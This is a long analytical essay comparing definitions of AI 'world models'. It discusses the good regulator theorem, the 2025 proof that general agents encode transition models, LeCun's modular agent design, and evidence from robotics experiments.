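The cases in the next table were chosen to be difficult. The thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature falls below its setting. The physics engine calculates how objects move from equations that programmers typed in. The chess program stores the board, applies hand-written rules and searches ahead. The lookup table, which someone filled in from recorded experience of a small world, gives the correct probabilities of what comes next after every possible history and action. The video generator turns a prompt into a finished clip. The reward-only model is MuZero, whose hidden state only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy. The chatbot is a language model that handles only text and cannot call other software.

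Entries in italics are judgements from the works themselves about such a system or a close relative. The others come from applying each definition's wording, and some are debatable.

| Definition | Thermostat | Physics engine | Chess program | Lookup table | Video generator | Reward-only model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | *Yes* | Yes | *Yes* |
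| Xing and colleagues | No | Yes | *Yes* | Yes | *No* | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chu and colleagues | No | No | No | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 1 or 2 | *Level 1* |
| Zeng, Hua and colleagues | No | No | No | No | *No* | No | No |
| *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* | No | Unclear | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tian and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | *No* | Unclear | Unclear |
| World Labs | Planner | Simulator | Planner | Renderer | *Renderer* | Planner | No |
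| Marcus | Borderline | *Yes* | *Yes* | No | *No* | No | *No* |

Taken literally, Li's description of a planner fits the thermostat, which receives an observation and a goal and outputs an action. She surely doesn't intend this, and elsewhere in the essay she says that world models learn the structure of space and time. But she does count as world models robot policies that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. This is the broad usage Zhu describes, under which the claim about general intelligence is nearly trivial.

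Counting the planner as part of the world model also weakens version E, the claim that a world model is nearly enough for general intelligence. Li describes the field's long-standing bet as the idea that "a sufficiently rich model of the world is all that any agent needs", which sounds like this weaker form of version E.

#### The physics engine

The physics engine counts as a world model under four of the definitions. Three exclude it, mainly because nobody trained it. Suppose developers train a neural network to imitate the engine until the two give identical answers. A definition that requires learning would include the network and exclude the engine, although an agent could plan equally well with either.

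Requiring a world model to be learned seems wrong if the question is what a world model *does*. Xing and colleagues don't require learning. They say that the Go program AlphaGo plans with a "known (trivial)" world model, meaning the rules of the game. Even Chu and colleagues, who define world models as learned or partly learned, describe Newton's laws as a world model in symbolic form.

Requiring learning makes more sense if the question is how to *build* a generally intelligent machine. Programmers can write down the rules of Go, but not the rules for how a customer will react to an offer, so a general system has to learn most of what it knows about the world. Still, the requirement shouldn't be absolute, because it would then exclude any inborn part of an animal's model, unless evolution counts as learning. Quanta Magazine lists whether a world model is innate or learned as an unsettled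 question, and Tenenbaum argues that brains start life with some modelling machinery.

#### The lookup table

The lookup table meets definitions based on behaviour but not those based on how a system works. It predicts perfectly and responds correctly to every action. It even meets the conditions of Tian and colleagues, because earlier actions are part of the history and so affect later predictions. The Shanghai definition excludes the table because the table compresses nothing. The probe-based definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would exclude it too.

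The corridor robot's transition model is also a table, with ten entries, so the problem can't be the table format. A table of whole histories makes the same predictions, but it needs more than a million entries to cover every sequence of twenty moves. If new wheels cut the slip rate from 20% to 10%, the robot has to correct eight of the ten entries in its transition model. (The other two are moves into the end walls, which leave the robot in place whether or not the wheels slip.) In the table of histories, nearly every entry is now wrong, and correcting one doesn't correct the others.

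The useful difference is whether the system treats histories that lead to the same state as the same, which Vafa and colleagues' compression measure tests. This difference matters most when the environment changes or the system has only limited experience. If neither condition ever held, the table of histories would be as useful as the small one, and denying that it is a world model would be a matter of taste. In practice, it is impossible to fill in such a table for any world of interesting size.

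#### The video generator and the chatbot

Xing and colleagues exclude Sora and Google's Veo because they produce fixed trajectories and can't show what would follow from a different action. A defender could reply that the prompt is a kind of action, since changing "the robot goes right" to "the robot turns round" changes the video. The definition by Chu and colleagues could support this reply, because its level 2 test allows changes to either the actions or the premise of a scene.

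But the prompt describes the whole clip in advance, and an agent needs to act partway through. The stricter definitions are right to exclude a generator that doesn't allow this, at least if the purpose is planning. But developers can remove this limitation by training a video generator further on recorded actions, as they have done with Nvidia's Cosmos.

The chatbot is harder to classify. Marcus thinks it clearly fails, because nobody can point to where a language model stores its facts about a person and updates them. His main evidence comes from chess, where ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. A computer scientist he cites got OpenAI's o3 to play an illegal move within four to six moves. Marcus accepts that a world model can be incomplete but requires it to be stable, and he concludes that these systems never form a proper model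 of the board.

These models are now well over a year old, and the evidence doesn't quite fit the definition anyway. An illegal move shows that the system failed to apply the rule, but the network may still represent the board, because language models can hold an accurate map and hardly use it. Flawless chess wouldn't prove that the representation is explicit either. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to establish that, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. Marcus describes their experiment as the only solid result of this kind he has seen.

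*Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten blog post in this debate, questions whether people meet the standard. It suggests that people have messy patterns of thought that at best approximate a world model. If so, strictly requiring explicit representations would exclude human minds, which inspired the idea. Marcus could reply that even an ant keeps a running estimate of its position so that it can walk straight home, and that this estimate is a stable, updatable representation.

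The verdict can also change when the chatbot can use other software. In the Schema system, the language model writes a human-readable program describing how a game works and revises the program as it plays. The combined system seems to meet Marcus's definition even if the language model alone does not.

### Whether the field needs one definition

Chu and colleagues think the confusion is a practical problem. A vision researcher may judge a world model by its image quality and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether it helps an agent do better, so both can report strong progress without anyone being able to compare their results. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) uses the term "visual conflation" for the related mistake of assuming that a model understands physics because its videos look real.

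In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, Li says that lawmakers need different rules for each of her three categories. A renderer might produce a beautiful picture of a new hospital wing without showing whether the building is sound. Engineers will rely on a simulator to test a bridge in high wind, so it has to get the forces right.

The phrase can also become a label for whatever current AI lacks. Mitchell wrote in 2023 that AI systems seemed to be missing "rich internal models of the world". Marcus blames the lack of a world model for invented book titles, a drawing of a puppy with five legs, and bad poker. Quanta Magazine notes that world models also gave prominent researchers "a convenient explanation" for things that language models could unexpectedly do. The term explains nothing if the presence or absence of a world model can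 account for any success or failure. To be useful, a definition must let researchers state in advance which failures would count as evidence against a world model.

Commercial interests add to the confusion. Associated Press' *'Godmother of AI' and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) reports that founders have been attracting money by moving to "world models". This gives companies a reason to use the term for what they sell. Nvidia defines world models as systems that learn how an environment behaves and generate videos of it (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, *A Step Toward World Models*, 2025), which describes its own product, Cosmos.

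Li calls simulators the most consequential of her three categories and places Marble, from her company World Labs, among them. Her definition allows this because it asks for a representation that is "geometrically, physically or dynamically faithful". Marble's scenes are static, so they wouldn't qualify if the definition required all three. Xing and colleagues had earlier criticised World Labs' demonstrations, saying that static scenes can't support planning or physical cause and effect.

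This is suggestive, but a company may also build a product because it believes in a definition. Li classes another of her company's models, RTFM, as a renderer, a category she considers less important. OpenWorldLib excludes text-to-video from its definition, though researchers from Kling, the video-generation group at the Chinese company Kuaishou, worked on it. Academics aren't neutral either, since Xing and colleagues propose their own architecture, which fits their definition.

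Zhang and colleagues, whose survey covers robots that handle objects, decline to choose a definition. They compare systems by their capabilities, whether or not the developers call them world models, and they don't want to exclude language models. Scientists often work without a single definition. Li points out that "state" means solid, liquid or gas to a chemist and a complete description of a situation to a physicist. Both can keep using the word because each knows which meaning is in use. Similarly, researchers can test whether Dreamer's predictions are accurate without agreeing with Marcus about databases.

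For most research, several precise senses seem more useful than a single definition. A single definition would have to leave out either tracking a situation, which interests people who study language models, or predicting what actions do, which interests people who build agents. The risk is that someone will use a result about one sense to support a claim about another.

The introduction to the robotics survey by Zhang and colleagues explains why robots need world models by citing Richens and colleagues for the claim that any agent able to generalise to multi-step tasks must *implicitly* learn a predictive model of its environment. The cited result supports version B, which says that a sufficiently general agent encodes a world model however its developers built it. But much of the survey is about models that developers train separately, many of them video generators, to help a robot plan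 or to produce practice data for it. Justifying those models requires something closer to version C, which says that developers should build the world model as a distinct component.

Version B doesn't support that step. If every sufficiently general robot ends up with an implicit model anyway, developers might not need to add a separate one. Zhang and colleagues later ask whether learning a world model is worth the cost and complexity, a question the cited result leaves open.

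## The proof that general agents contain a world model

The main argument for version B, that every sufficiently general agent encodes a world model, is a theorem from 2025. In the theorem, "world model" has its reinforcement learning meaning, an approximate transition function. The theorem challenges a view that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had made famous by the early 1990s. It also improves on a much older proof that doesn't establish the claim in its title.

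### Robots that look instead of remembering

Early mobile robots such as Shakey, built in the late 1960s, sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned a path through it and followed the path. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, points out how slow these robots were, even with the most powerful computers available and in rooms that hardly changed. Most of the computing went into perception and building the model, and little into planning and acting.

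Brooks built robots out of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, that connected sensors to movements. A robot of this kind senses an obstacle directly instead of looking up its position in a stored map. Brooks summed up the idea as "The world is its own best model." He reported that his first such robot did better than an older model-building robot on comparable tasks, with much less computation. He also denied exaggerating to make a point, and said the approach could extend to intelligence as a whole.

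Brooks objected to complete, objective models in which every object has its own entry, which is a narrower target than the slogan suggests. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study that shares its title with one of his papers, quotes him as accepting "representations which are partial models of the world". Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a creature can do a startling amount without reasoning, but argued that what it can do without concepts is limited.

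A robot can see where things are now, but not what would happen if it went left instead of right. Brooks's robots could manage without much of this second kind of information because their designers had chosen behaviours that suited their tasks, much as "always go right" suits the corridor. This leaves open whether an agent could still manage without it when anyone may give it a new task. Brooks warned that nobody could yet say what intelligence requires, and that researchers could at best show that some approach was sufficient.

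### The good regulator theorem

Twenty years earlier, Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, had offered a proof that models are necessary. People still cite it for that conclusion. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, such as a thermostat or the part of a cow's brain that controls its blood temperature. Let $S$ be the state of the system, $R$ the regulator's response and $Z$ the outcome, which depends on both. Conant and Ashby call the regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

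$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

Entropy is low when the outcome is predictable. Suppose that in some state the regulator's responses sometimes lead to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes to $z_2$. The regulator isn't optimal, because it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing a response that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it would still be optimal if it used only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state, so its response is a function of the state, $h: S \to R$.

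The theorem uses "model" to mean only this function, which can even be constant. "Always go right" assigns the same action to every cell, so by this standard it could count as a model of the corridor. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Their proof lets the regulator respond directly to the state, so it does not have to infer anything. A predictable outcome can also be a bad one, since a robot whose battery always dies in cell 1 has an outcome with zero entropy.

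Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He proposes a repair in which the regulator receives information in two stages. It first gets some evidence $X$ about the state and stores a summary of it, $M$. Later it gets a second piece of information, $Y$, which determines the task, and it has to act on $M$ and $Y$ alone. Wentworth proves that $M$ must contain exactly the probabilities that the evidence supports, $P(S \mid X)$, in some code or other, if the following conditions hold:

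- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- It has to store information until it learns its task.
- It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities would call for different actions in at least one task.

The corridor robot that can sense only walls shows why the variety of tasks matters. Between the two ends, it often knows only the probability that it is in each cell. It can forget these probabilities and keep going right if its only task is to reach the charger, but it needs to remember them if someone may later ask it to bet on any cell at any odds.

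The repaired theorem justifies its title much better, but its model is an estimate of the present state. In neural network terms, this is closer to an internal world representation than to a transition model. Wentworth also proves a weaker result for a regulator with imperfect knowledge, but wasn't sure that it held when the aim was to minimise entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version for that case.

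### The 2025 theorem

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind, supports version B most directly. It proves that an agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities of its environment if the agent is good enough at a wide enough range of tasks. The paper distinguishes this from finding a representation of the state, as in the Othello experiments.

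They assume a simple environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and rules that never change. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and it always knows which state it is in. The corridor meets these conditions if the robot has a sensor that reads the cell number. They also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

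The agent receives a goal instead of a reward. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals arrange several of these sub-goals in a sequence, and a goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to repair a machine through a series of steps *or* find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

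The *failure rate*, $\delta$, compares the agent with the best possible agent, so it doesn't penalise the agent for goals that are simply hard. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest chance any agent could have. With $\delta = 0.1$, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 50% of the time.

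Let $p$ be the true probability of some transition, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and let $\hat{p}$ be the estimate that the proof extracts from the agent's choices. Theorem 1 guarantees that

$$\left|\hat{p} - p\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

for any depth $n$ greater than 1. If $p = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.16 for $n = 20$ and 0.05 for $n = 200$. Even a poor agent has to encode accurate probabilities if its goals are deep enough. With $\delta = 0.9$, it may have only a tenth of a perfect agent's chance of success, but the error is still at most 0.05 once the depth reaches about 1,700.

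### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The proof includes a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose that the corridor robot's wheels have worn, so that going right from cell 3 now takes it to cell 4 with probability 0.7. An experimenter who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Go left first. Then, in ten tries at going right from cell 3, reach cell 4 *more than* $k$ times.
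- Go right first. Then, in ten tries at going right from cell 3, reach cell 4 *at most* $k$ times.

The robot's first move only shows which option it has chosen. After each try the robot returns to cell 3, which it can always do eventually. It can't influence how many tries succeed, so a perfect robot picks the option that is more likely to come true.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ successes | Better opening move |
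|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Left |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Left |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Right |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Right |

The experimenter raises $k$ one step at a time until the robot's opening move switches from left to right. Here it switches at $k = 7$, which gives an estimate of 7/10. The estimate depends only on the opening move, so the experimenter doesn't need to watch the ten tries.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 might choose the less likely option, but only when that option is at least 90% as likely as the other. In this example, the two are never that close, so the robot still has to switch at 7. An experimenter who sees a switch at 7 and knows the failure rate can conclude that the true probability is between about 0.64 and 0.75.

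A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in it. Each try adds two sub-goals, going right from cell 3 and then landing (or not landing) in cell 4, and the opening move adds one more. A goal with $m$ tries therefore has depth $n = 2m + 1$, so ten tries give a depth of 21 and a hundred give 201. At depth 21, the theorem's bound is 0.15, much looser than the range the experimenter found, because the formula must hold for every failure rate. For small $\delta$ and large $n$, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ plus $1/n$.

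Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the complete transition function. This result is stronger than showing that the agent behaves *as if* it had a model. Decision theorists such as Leonard Savage proved that a sufficiently consistent agent acts as if it had beliefs and preferences, but those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues point out that one can even fit a world model to a policy of acting at random. Their procedure recovers the real probabilities because the agent has to succeed in the real environment.

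### Agents that look one step ahead

The argument depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also consider *myopic* agents, which care only about the state immediately after their first action. They prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices can't be used to narrow down any transition probability.

To choose well, such an agent only has to know the best action for each goal. A robot in cell 3 whose goal is to be in cell 4 at the next step should go right whether its wheels slip 10% or 60% of the time. Its choice doesn't even show that going right works better than going left, since a perfect agent may choose either action when both are equally good. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) connects this with the failure of the good regulator theorem, since in both cases a trivial policy can be enough for immediate control.

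This also explains how the model-free corridor robot can do so well at its single task. The proof can recover the slip rate because it uses the agent's choices across many goals, much as adding policies and functions narrows the set of models that satisfy value equivalence.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. Using goals of nominal depth 50, they recovered the transition probabilities with an average error of 0.157 from the agents with the least experience and 0.034 from those with the most.

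All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition for any useful value of $\delta$. The procedure still worked, and its average error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that the procedure works if an agent is good on average, at least in small environments.

The experiment provides limited evidence about version B because the agents were model-based. Each one learned an explicit transition model from its experience and planned with it. The extraction procedure used only the agent's choices, so the experiment fairly tested whether the procedure can recover an existing model, but it didn't test whether an agent trained without a model forms one. For agents with 500 steps of experience, increasing the depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because the procedure was recovering the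 agents' own inaccurate models.

Richens and colleagues' theory also covers an agent that acts almost optimally by the standards of its own model. The same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is right. This could help us find out what an agent expects to happen, but it assumes that the agent has a model.

### Random policies and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, that the agent chooses deterministically and that it can see which state it is in.

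Randomness makes the extraction harder. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$" succeeds half the time whatever $k$ is, because exactly one of the two comes true. It therefore meets the condition for $\delta = 0.5$ on all these goals without any information about its wheels. Cifuentes proves that the procedure still works when $\delta$ is below 0.5, if the experimenter looks for the point where the agent starts to *favour* the other option. The guarantee is weaker, though. For the worn wheels, with $\delta = 0.1$ and a hundred tries, the maximum error rises from about 0.05 to 0.07.

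The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent and it never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the tries, and navigating well can't improve its chance of success. It only has to choose the right option at the start. Cifuentes notes that the agent could achieve such a goal without knowing it.

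He acknowledges that this result is weak. The goals refer to the true states, which the agent can't see. If they referred to its observations, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could perform perfectly without knowing anything about how that world works. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. Real agents usually have deadlines and goals that someone can check by observation, so the extension covers fewer realistic cases than its title suggests.

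Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original goal with ten tries covers 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. Each of his goals offers a choice between just two sequences, such as ten successes in a row or three failures in a row. With the worn wheels, a perfect robot would choose ten successes (2.8%) over three failures (2.7%), but three failures over eleven successes (2.0%). These two choices show that the probability of success is between about 0.698 and 0.712.

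### What changes when the environment changes

The 2025 theorem is about an agent that faces new goals in a fixed environment. In 2024, Richens and Everitt published a companion result about an agent that faces changes in its environment. As *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises it, any agent that does well across a family of interventions on the process that generates its data must have learned an approximate *causal* model of that process. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended this result in 2025 to problems with a series of decisions.

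A causal model contains more information than a transition function. Suppose the charger has a lamp and a buzzer that nearly always come on in the same time step. The transition function gives the probability of each combination, which is all the robot needs to pursue any goal in the corridor as it is. Now suppose someone removes the bulb. If the lamp's circuit drives the buzzer, the buzzer may stop too, but if the buzzer drives the lamp, it will still sound. The same transition function is compatible with both wirings. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

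Cognitive scientists mean more than this by a world model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* observes that a transition function isn't enough to determine what would have happened in a different case. The ten transition cases give the slip rate for each action, but if the robot's wheels slipped on a move to the right, the cases don't record whether the same patch of oil would have made them slip on a move to the left. An agent can therefore satisfy the 2025 theorem without being able to imagine alternatives to the past, an ability that Mitchell includes in the human case.

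### From the theorem to real AI systems

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This is right if it means that training an agent to be general in their sense is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. But model-free *training* remains possible. The theorem implies only that if such training produces a general agent, the agent's policy will encode a transition model.

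"Encode" is used in a weak sense here. The theorem shows that an outside experimenter could calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses a model, for example to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. Nothing in the table would look like a transition model, and the experimenter would have to assemble one from many entries.

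They answer this concern partly by arguing that the agent's choices are a function of its activations, so the information must be somewhere in them. That is true, but it doesn't follow that a simple probe could find the information, or that the rest of the network uses it as a model. They also suggest that a few simple tasks may force an agent to learn enough, in principle, to handle any task in the environment. In practice, the gap between having the information and using it is large. In AutumnBench, an agent that received the true rules of each environment still did worse than people.

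They argue that their method has advantages over probing. It needs no access to the network's activations and no labelled examples, and the same procedure works for every agent that meets the conditions. It also doesn't train a probe, which might itself contain the world model. They concede that their test would fail an agent that knows its environment but plans badly, whereas a probe might find what that agent knows.

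They also object to intervention experiments, in which researchers edit an agent's representations and check whether it responds consistently. They argue that an agent that does so is in effect adapting well to interventions, which by the 2024 result only an agent with a causal model can do. Treating consistent behaviour as proof of a world model therefore "risks circular reasoning".

The objection seems too strong for the Othello experiments. Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT would choose legal moves for the edited board, and it could have failed. A test isn't circular merely because a system needs the property in question to pass it. The 2025 theorem has a similar structure, since it assumes a level of competence that only a system with accurate information could have.

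How much the theorem shows about real systems depends on whether that starting point is reasonable. The goals in the proof are close to bets on how often a particular transition will happen, so it is not surprising that an agent that judges such bets almost perfectly encodes the odds. In the theorem's defence, ordinary tasks can involve the same judgement. The maintenance robot, for example, has to weigh its chance of repairing the machine against its chance of finding an engineer. But ordinary tasks combine many transitions at once, and an agent may do well at them with rough estimates or rules of thumb.

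Nobody has shown that any existing AI system meets the bound on every goal the proof requires. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof uses only a small set of simple goals, with the number per transition roughly equal to the depth of the goals. Two papers from 2026 make the requirement more realistic. *What Capable Agents Must Know* requires the agent to do well only on average across a set of diagnostic goals, and allows it to act at random. *World Models in Pieces* accounts for general agents being better at some things than others. It ties each part of the model to the goals that depend on it, so an agent that reliably achieves goals about one transition must encode that transition, whatever it does elsewhere. This describes current systems more plausibly, but it supports a weaker version B, in which a capable agent has accurate knowledge of some parts of its environment and possibly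 none of others.

Rare events are a likely gap in the agent's world model. The theorem limits only the absolute error, and a small absolute error can still matter. For a transition with a true probability of 1%, the bound at $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 200$ is about 0.0105, slightly more than the probability itself. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an agent that treats the transition as impossible, even if it is as serious as a robot falling down the stairs.

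The assumptions about the environment are also far from everyday life. Broken vases don't mend, so an agent can't always return to an earlier state. The rules of many situations change, and nobody can list all the states of a kitchen. Even the small test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Richens and colleagues expect the limits on agents to be stricter in more realistic environments because there is more to learn, which may be right but isn't part of the proof.

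The theorem also measures what an agent can do without practice. The agent's first move has to be a good one, so it must have information about the environment beforehand. A person playing an unfamiliar game would fail this test, however quickly they then learned it. Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring generality by the speed of learning, and by that measure the person is a better example than an agent that already knows every transition. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to learn as they go wherever nobody can model the environment in advance. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* examines what an agent's memory has to contain in this case, where the agent must work out the structure of its environment from its own experience.

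## The argument for building a world model in, premise by premise

The theorem on general agents supports version B, which is compatible with training one network and letting a transition model form inside it. Under version C, developers should build the model as a distinct component for the agent to plan with, and under version D, the model must come from sensory data and action, not mainly from text. Both versions need further argument. LeCun has made the fullest case, and its core predates ChatGPT. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a complete agent and calls the design and training of its world model the main obstacle to real progress in AI over the coming decades.

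### An agent in six modules

The agent in the 2022 paper has these parts:

- The *perception* module estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The *world model* fills in what perception missed and predicts future states, including the results of actions that the agent is only considering.
- The *cost* module assigns each state a number for how bad it is. Designers fix one part of it, the intrinsic cost, which covers such things as damage or a low battery. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs.
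- The *short-term memory* stores past, current and predicted states along with their costs.
- The *actor* proposes sequences of actions.
- The *configurator* adjusts all the other modules to the task at hand.

The agent can act in two ways. In Mode 1, a policy turns the estimated state directly into an action, without using the world model. In Mode 2, the actor proposes a sequence of actions $a[0], a[1], \dots$, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up how bad they are:

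$$s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t]), \qquad F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t])$$

The actor then looks for an action sequence with a lower total $F$, carries out the first action of the best one it finds, and starts again from the next observation.

Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 3 with two moves left. A state has a cost of 0 if the robot is in the charger's cell and 1 otherwise. If the robot moves right twice, the expected cost is 1 after the first move and 0.36 after the second, because it has a 64% chance of having reached the charger by then. The total is 1.36. Every other sequence has a total expected cost of 2, so the robot goes right.

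As LeCun acknowledges, this is model predictive control, which engineers have used for decades. In his version, the system learns the model and part of the cost function. He also wants the model to predict latent representations, as a JEPA does, at several levels of abstraction, so that a car could plan to "turn left at the fork" before working out any wheel angles.

The paper is a proposal, and no experiment in it tests the whole design. V-JEPA 2 later ran the central loop on a robot arm, using distance from a picture of the goal as the cost function. On the longest tasks, however, people supplied the intermediate goals, a job the proposal assigns to the configurator.

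### Does planning need an explicit prediction?

An agent can't sensibly choose between two actions it has never tried unless it has some information about what each would lead to. Without a model, it has to find out by acting, which is slow and sometimes dangerous. In 2022 LeCun argued that language models were poorly suited to this kind of choice because they had no way to search for a good course of action, and because "dynamically specifying a goal in such models is essentially impossible".

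The information about consequences could be implicit, though. The model-free Sokoban agent formed and revised plans with no transition model of its own. In LeCun's design, too, once Mode 2 has found good actions, the system can train the Mode 1 policy to produce them directly. The resulting policy depends on earlier predictions but makes none when it acts. Predictions therefore seem necessary at some point, but perhaps only during training.

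A robotics experiment separates the two possibilities. A *world-action model* is a robot policy, usually built on a video generator, that learns to predict future video as well as the robot's movements. Most generate future video before or while choosing what to do. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a world-action model with about six billion parameters and tested them on RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots.

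| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Learns to predict video, but doesn't generate it when acting | 91.8% |
| Generates video and movements together | 90.6% |
| Generates video first, then movements | 91.3% |
| Never learns to predict video | 83.8% |

Learning to predict raised the success rate by eight percentage points, but generating the prediction at the moment of action didn't raise it further. The version that skipped this step ran more than four times as fast as existing systems that include it.

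This seems to count against the part of version C that says the agent should *plan* with its predictive component. But LeCun could fairly object that none of the four versions planned in his sense. A transition model predicts what follows from a given action, whereas these networks predict what the robot will see given the current image and the instruction. They generate one future, in which the robot is doing its task, and don't compare it with alternatives, such as one in which the robot reaches from the other side. The experiment is good evidence that generating a single future adds little, but it doesn't show whether comparing several would help.

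### The teenager who learns to drive

LeCun's favourite example is that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. A reinforcement learning system might have to take a bend too fast thousands of times before it learns to slow down. The teenager already knows enough physics to expect a skid. LeCun thinks people acquire this knowledge in infancy, mostly by watching, since babies can do little in their first months. Infants learn that hidden objects still exist before they learn about gravity and inertia, which suggests that the more abstract ideas build on the simpler ones.

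One objection is that the 20 hours are only the last stage of the teenager's training. Evolution supplied the eyes, the sense of balance and perhaps some expectations about objects. Engineers designed cars and roads to suit human reactions, and an instructor explains what to do.

Evolution's role does little to weaken version C, because a partly inborn model is still a model, and Tenenbaum argues for building machines on that basis. But evolution's role does weaken the inference that a machine could learn everything a child knows by watching video. The instructor is a bigger problem for version D, because a four-word instruction like "Brake before the bend" saves the learner several skids.

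To keep the comparison fair, we also shouldn't count a robot's earlier training on video as practice if we don't count the teenager's earlier life. V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot recordings after training on internet video, and *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a world-action model that adapted to a new robot from 30 minutes of play data. Picking things up is much simpler than driving, but these results support LeCun's view that knowing how the world behaves makes a new skill quicker to learn.

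They don't show that this knowledge has to be in a separate component, or that it can't come from text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which has no built-in simulator, worked out many of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in about as few actions as good human players. But those are simple grid games, which are very different from a wet road.

For that reason LeCun still points to machines in the physical world. In July 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he said that domestic robots and cars that can drive themselves anywhere were still missing. He is right that something is missing, and it could be a world model, but it could also be better robot hands, more robot data or greater reliability. Nobody has used his design to build such a car either.

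### A child's eyes and the internet's text

The 2022 paper says that much of human common sense "is not represented in any text". LeCun has since tried to put numbers on this. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records one version of the calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends signals to the brain along a million nerve fibres, which LeCun took to carry 10 bytes a second each:

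$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

A large language model learns from about $10^{13}$ tokens, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes at two bytes per token. The child receives more than 50 times as much data.

By July 2026, LeCun's estimates no longer put the child ahead. The Next Web reports that he now puts both the child's visual input and all the text on the internet at about $10^{14}$ bytes. His new figure for the child corresponds to roughly one byte per fibre per second. Other estimates of what the optic nerves carry range from 1 to 10 megabits a second in total, which over 16,000 hours gives between $7 \times 10^{12}$ and $7 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. Depending on the estimate, a four-year-old has taken in between about a third and more than 50 times as much data as the $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of text in the older calculation. The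 comparison is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

A deeper problem is that bytes don't measure usable information. An hour of film of the corridor robot standing still fills a large file but doesn't show how often its wheels slip. The sentence "the wheels slip one time in five" takes up about 30 bytes and gives the answer, although somebody had to measure the slipping first.

LeCun answers that redundancy is an advantage. A system that learns by predicting one part of its input from another can learn only if the parts are related, and in video they nearly always are. This is correct. Random noise cannot be compressed, so by one measure it is full of information, yet a predictor can learn nothing from it. But if redundancy helps, the number of bytes is irrelevant, and the argument depends on whether video contains regularities that a general agent needs and that text leaves out.

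Children born blind receive none of the visual input in the calculation, yet they grow up to be intelligent. They still touch things, move around and hear, so their example counts against vision as a requirement but not against version D as a whole, which requires sensory data and action of some kind.

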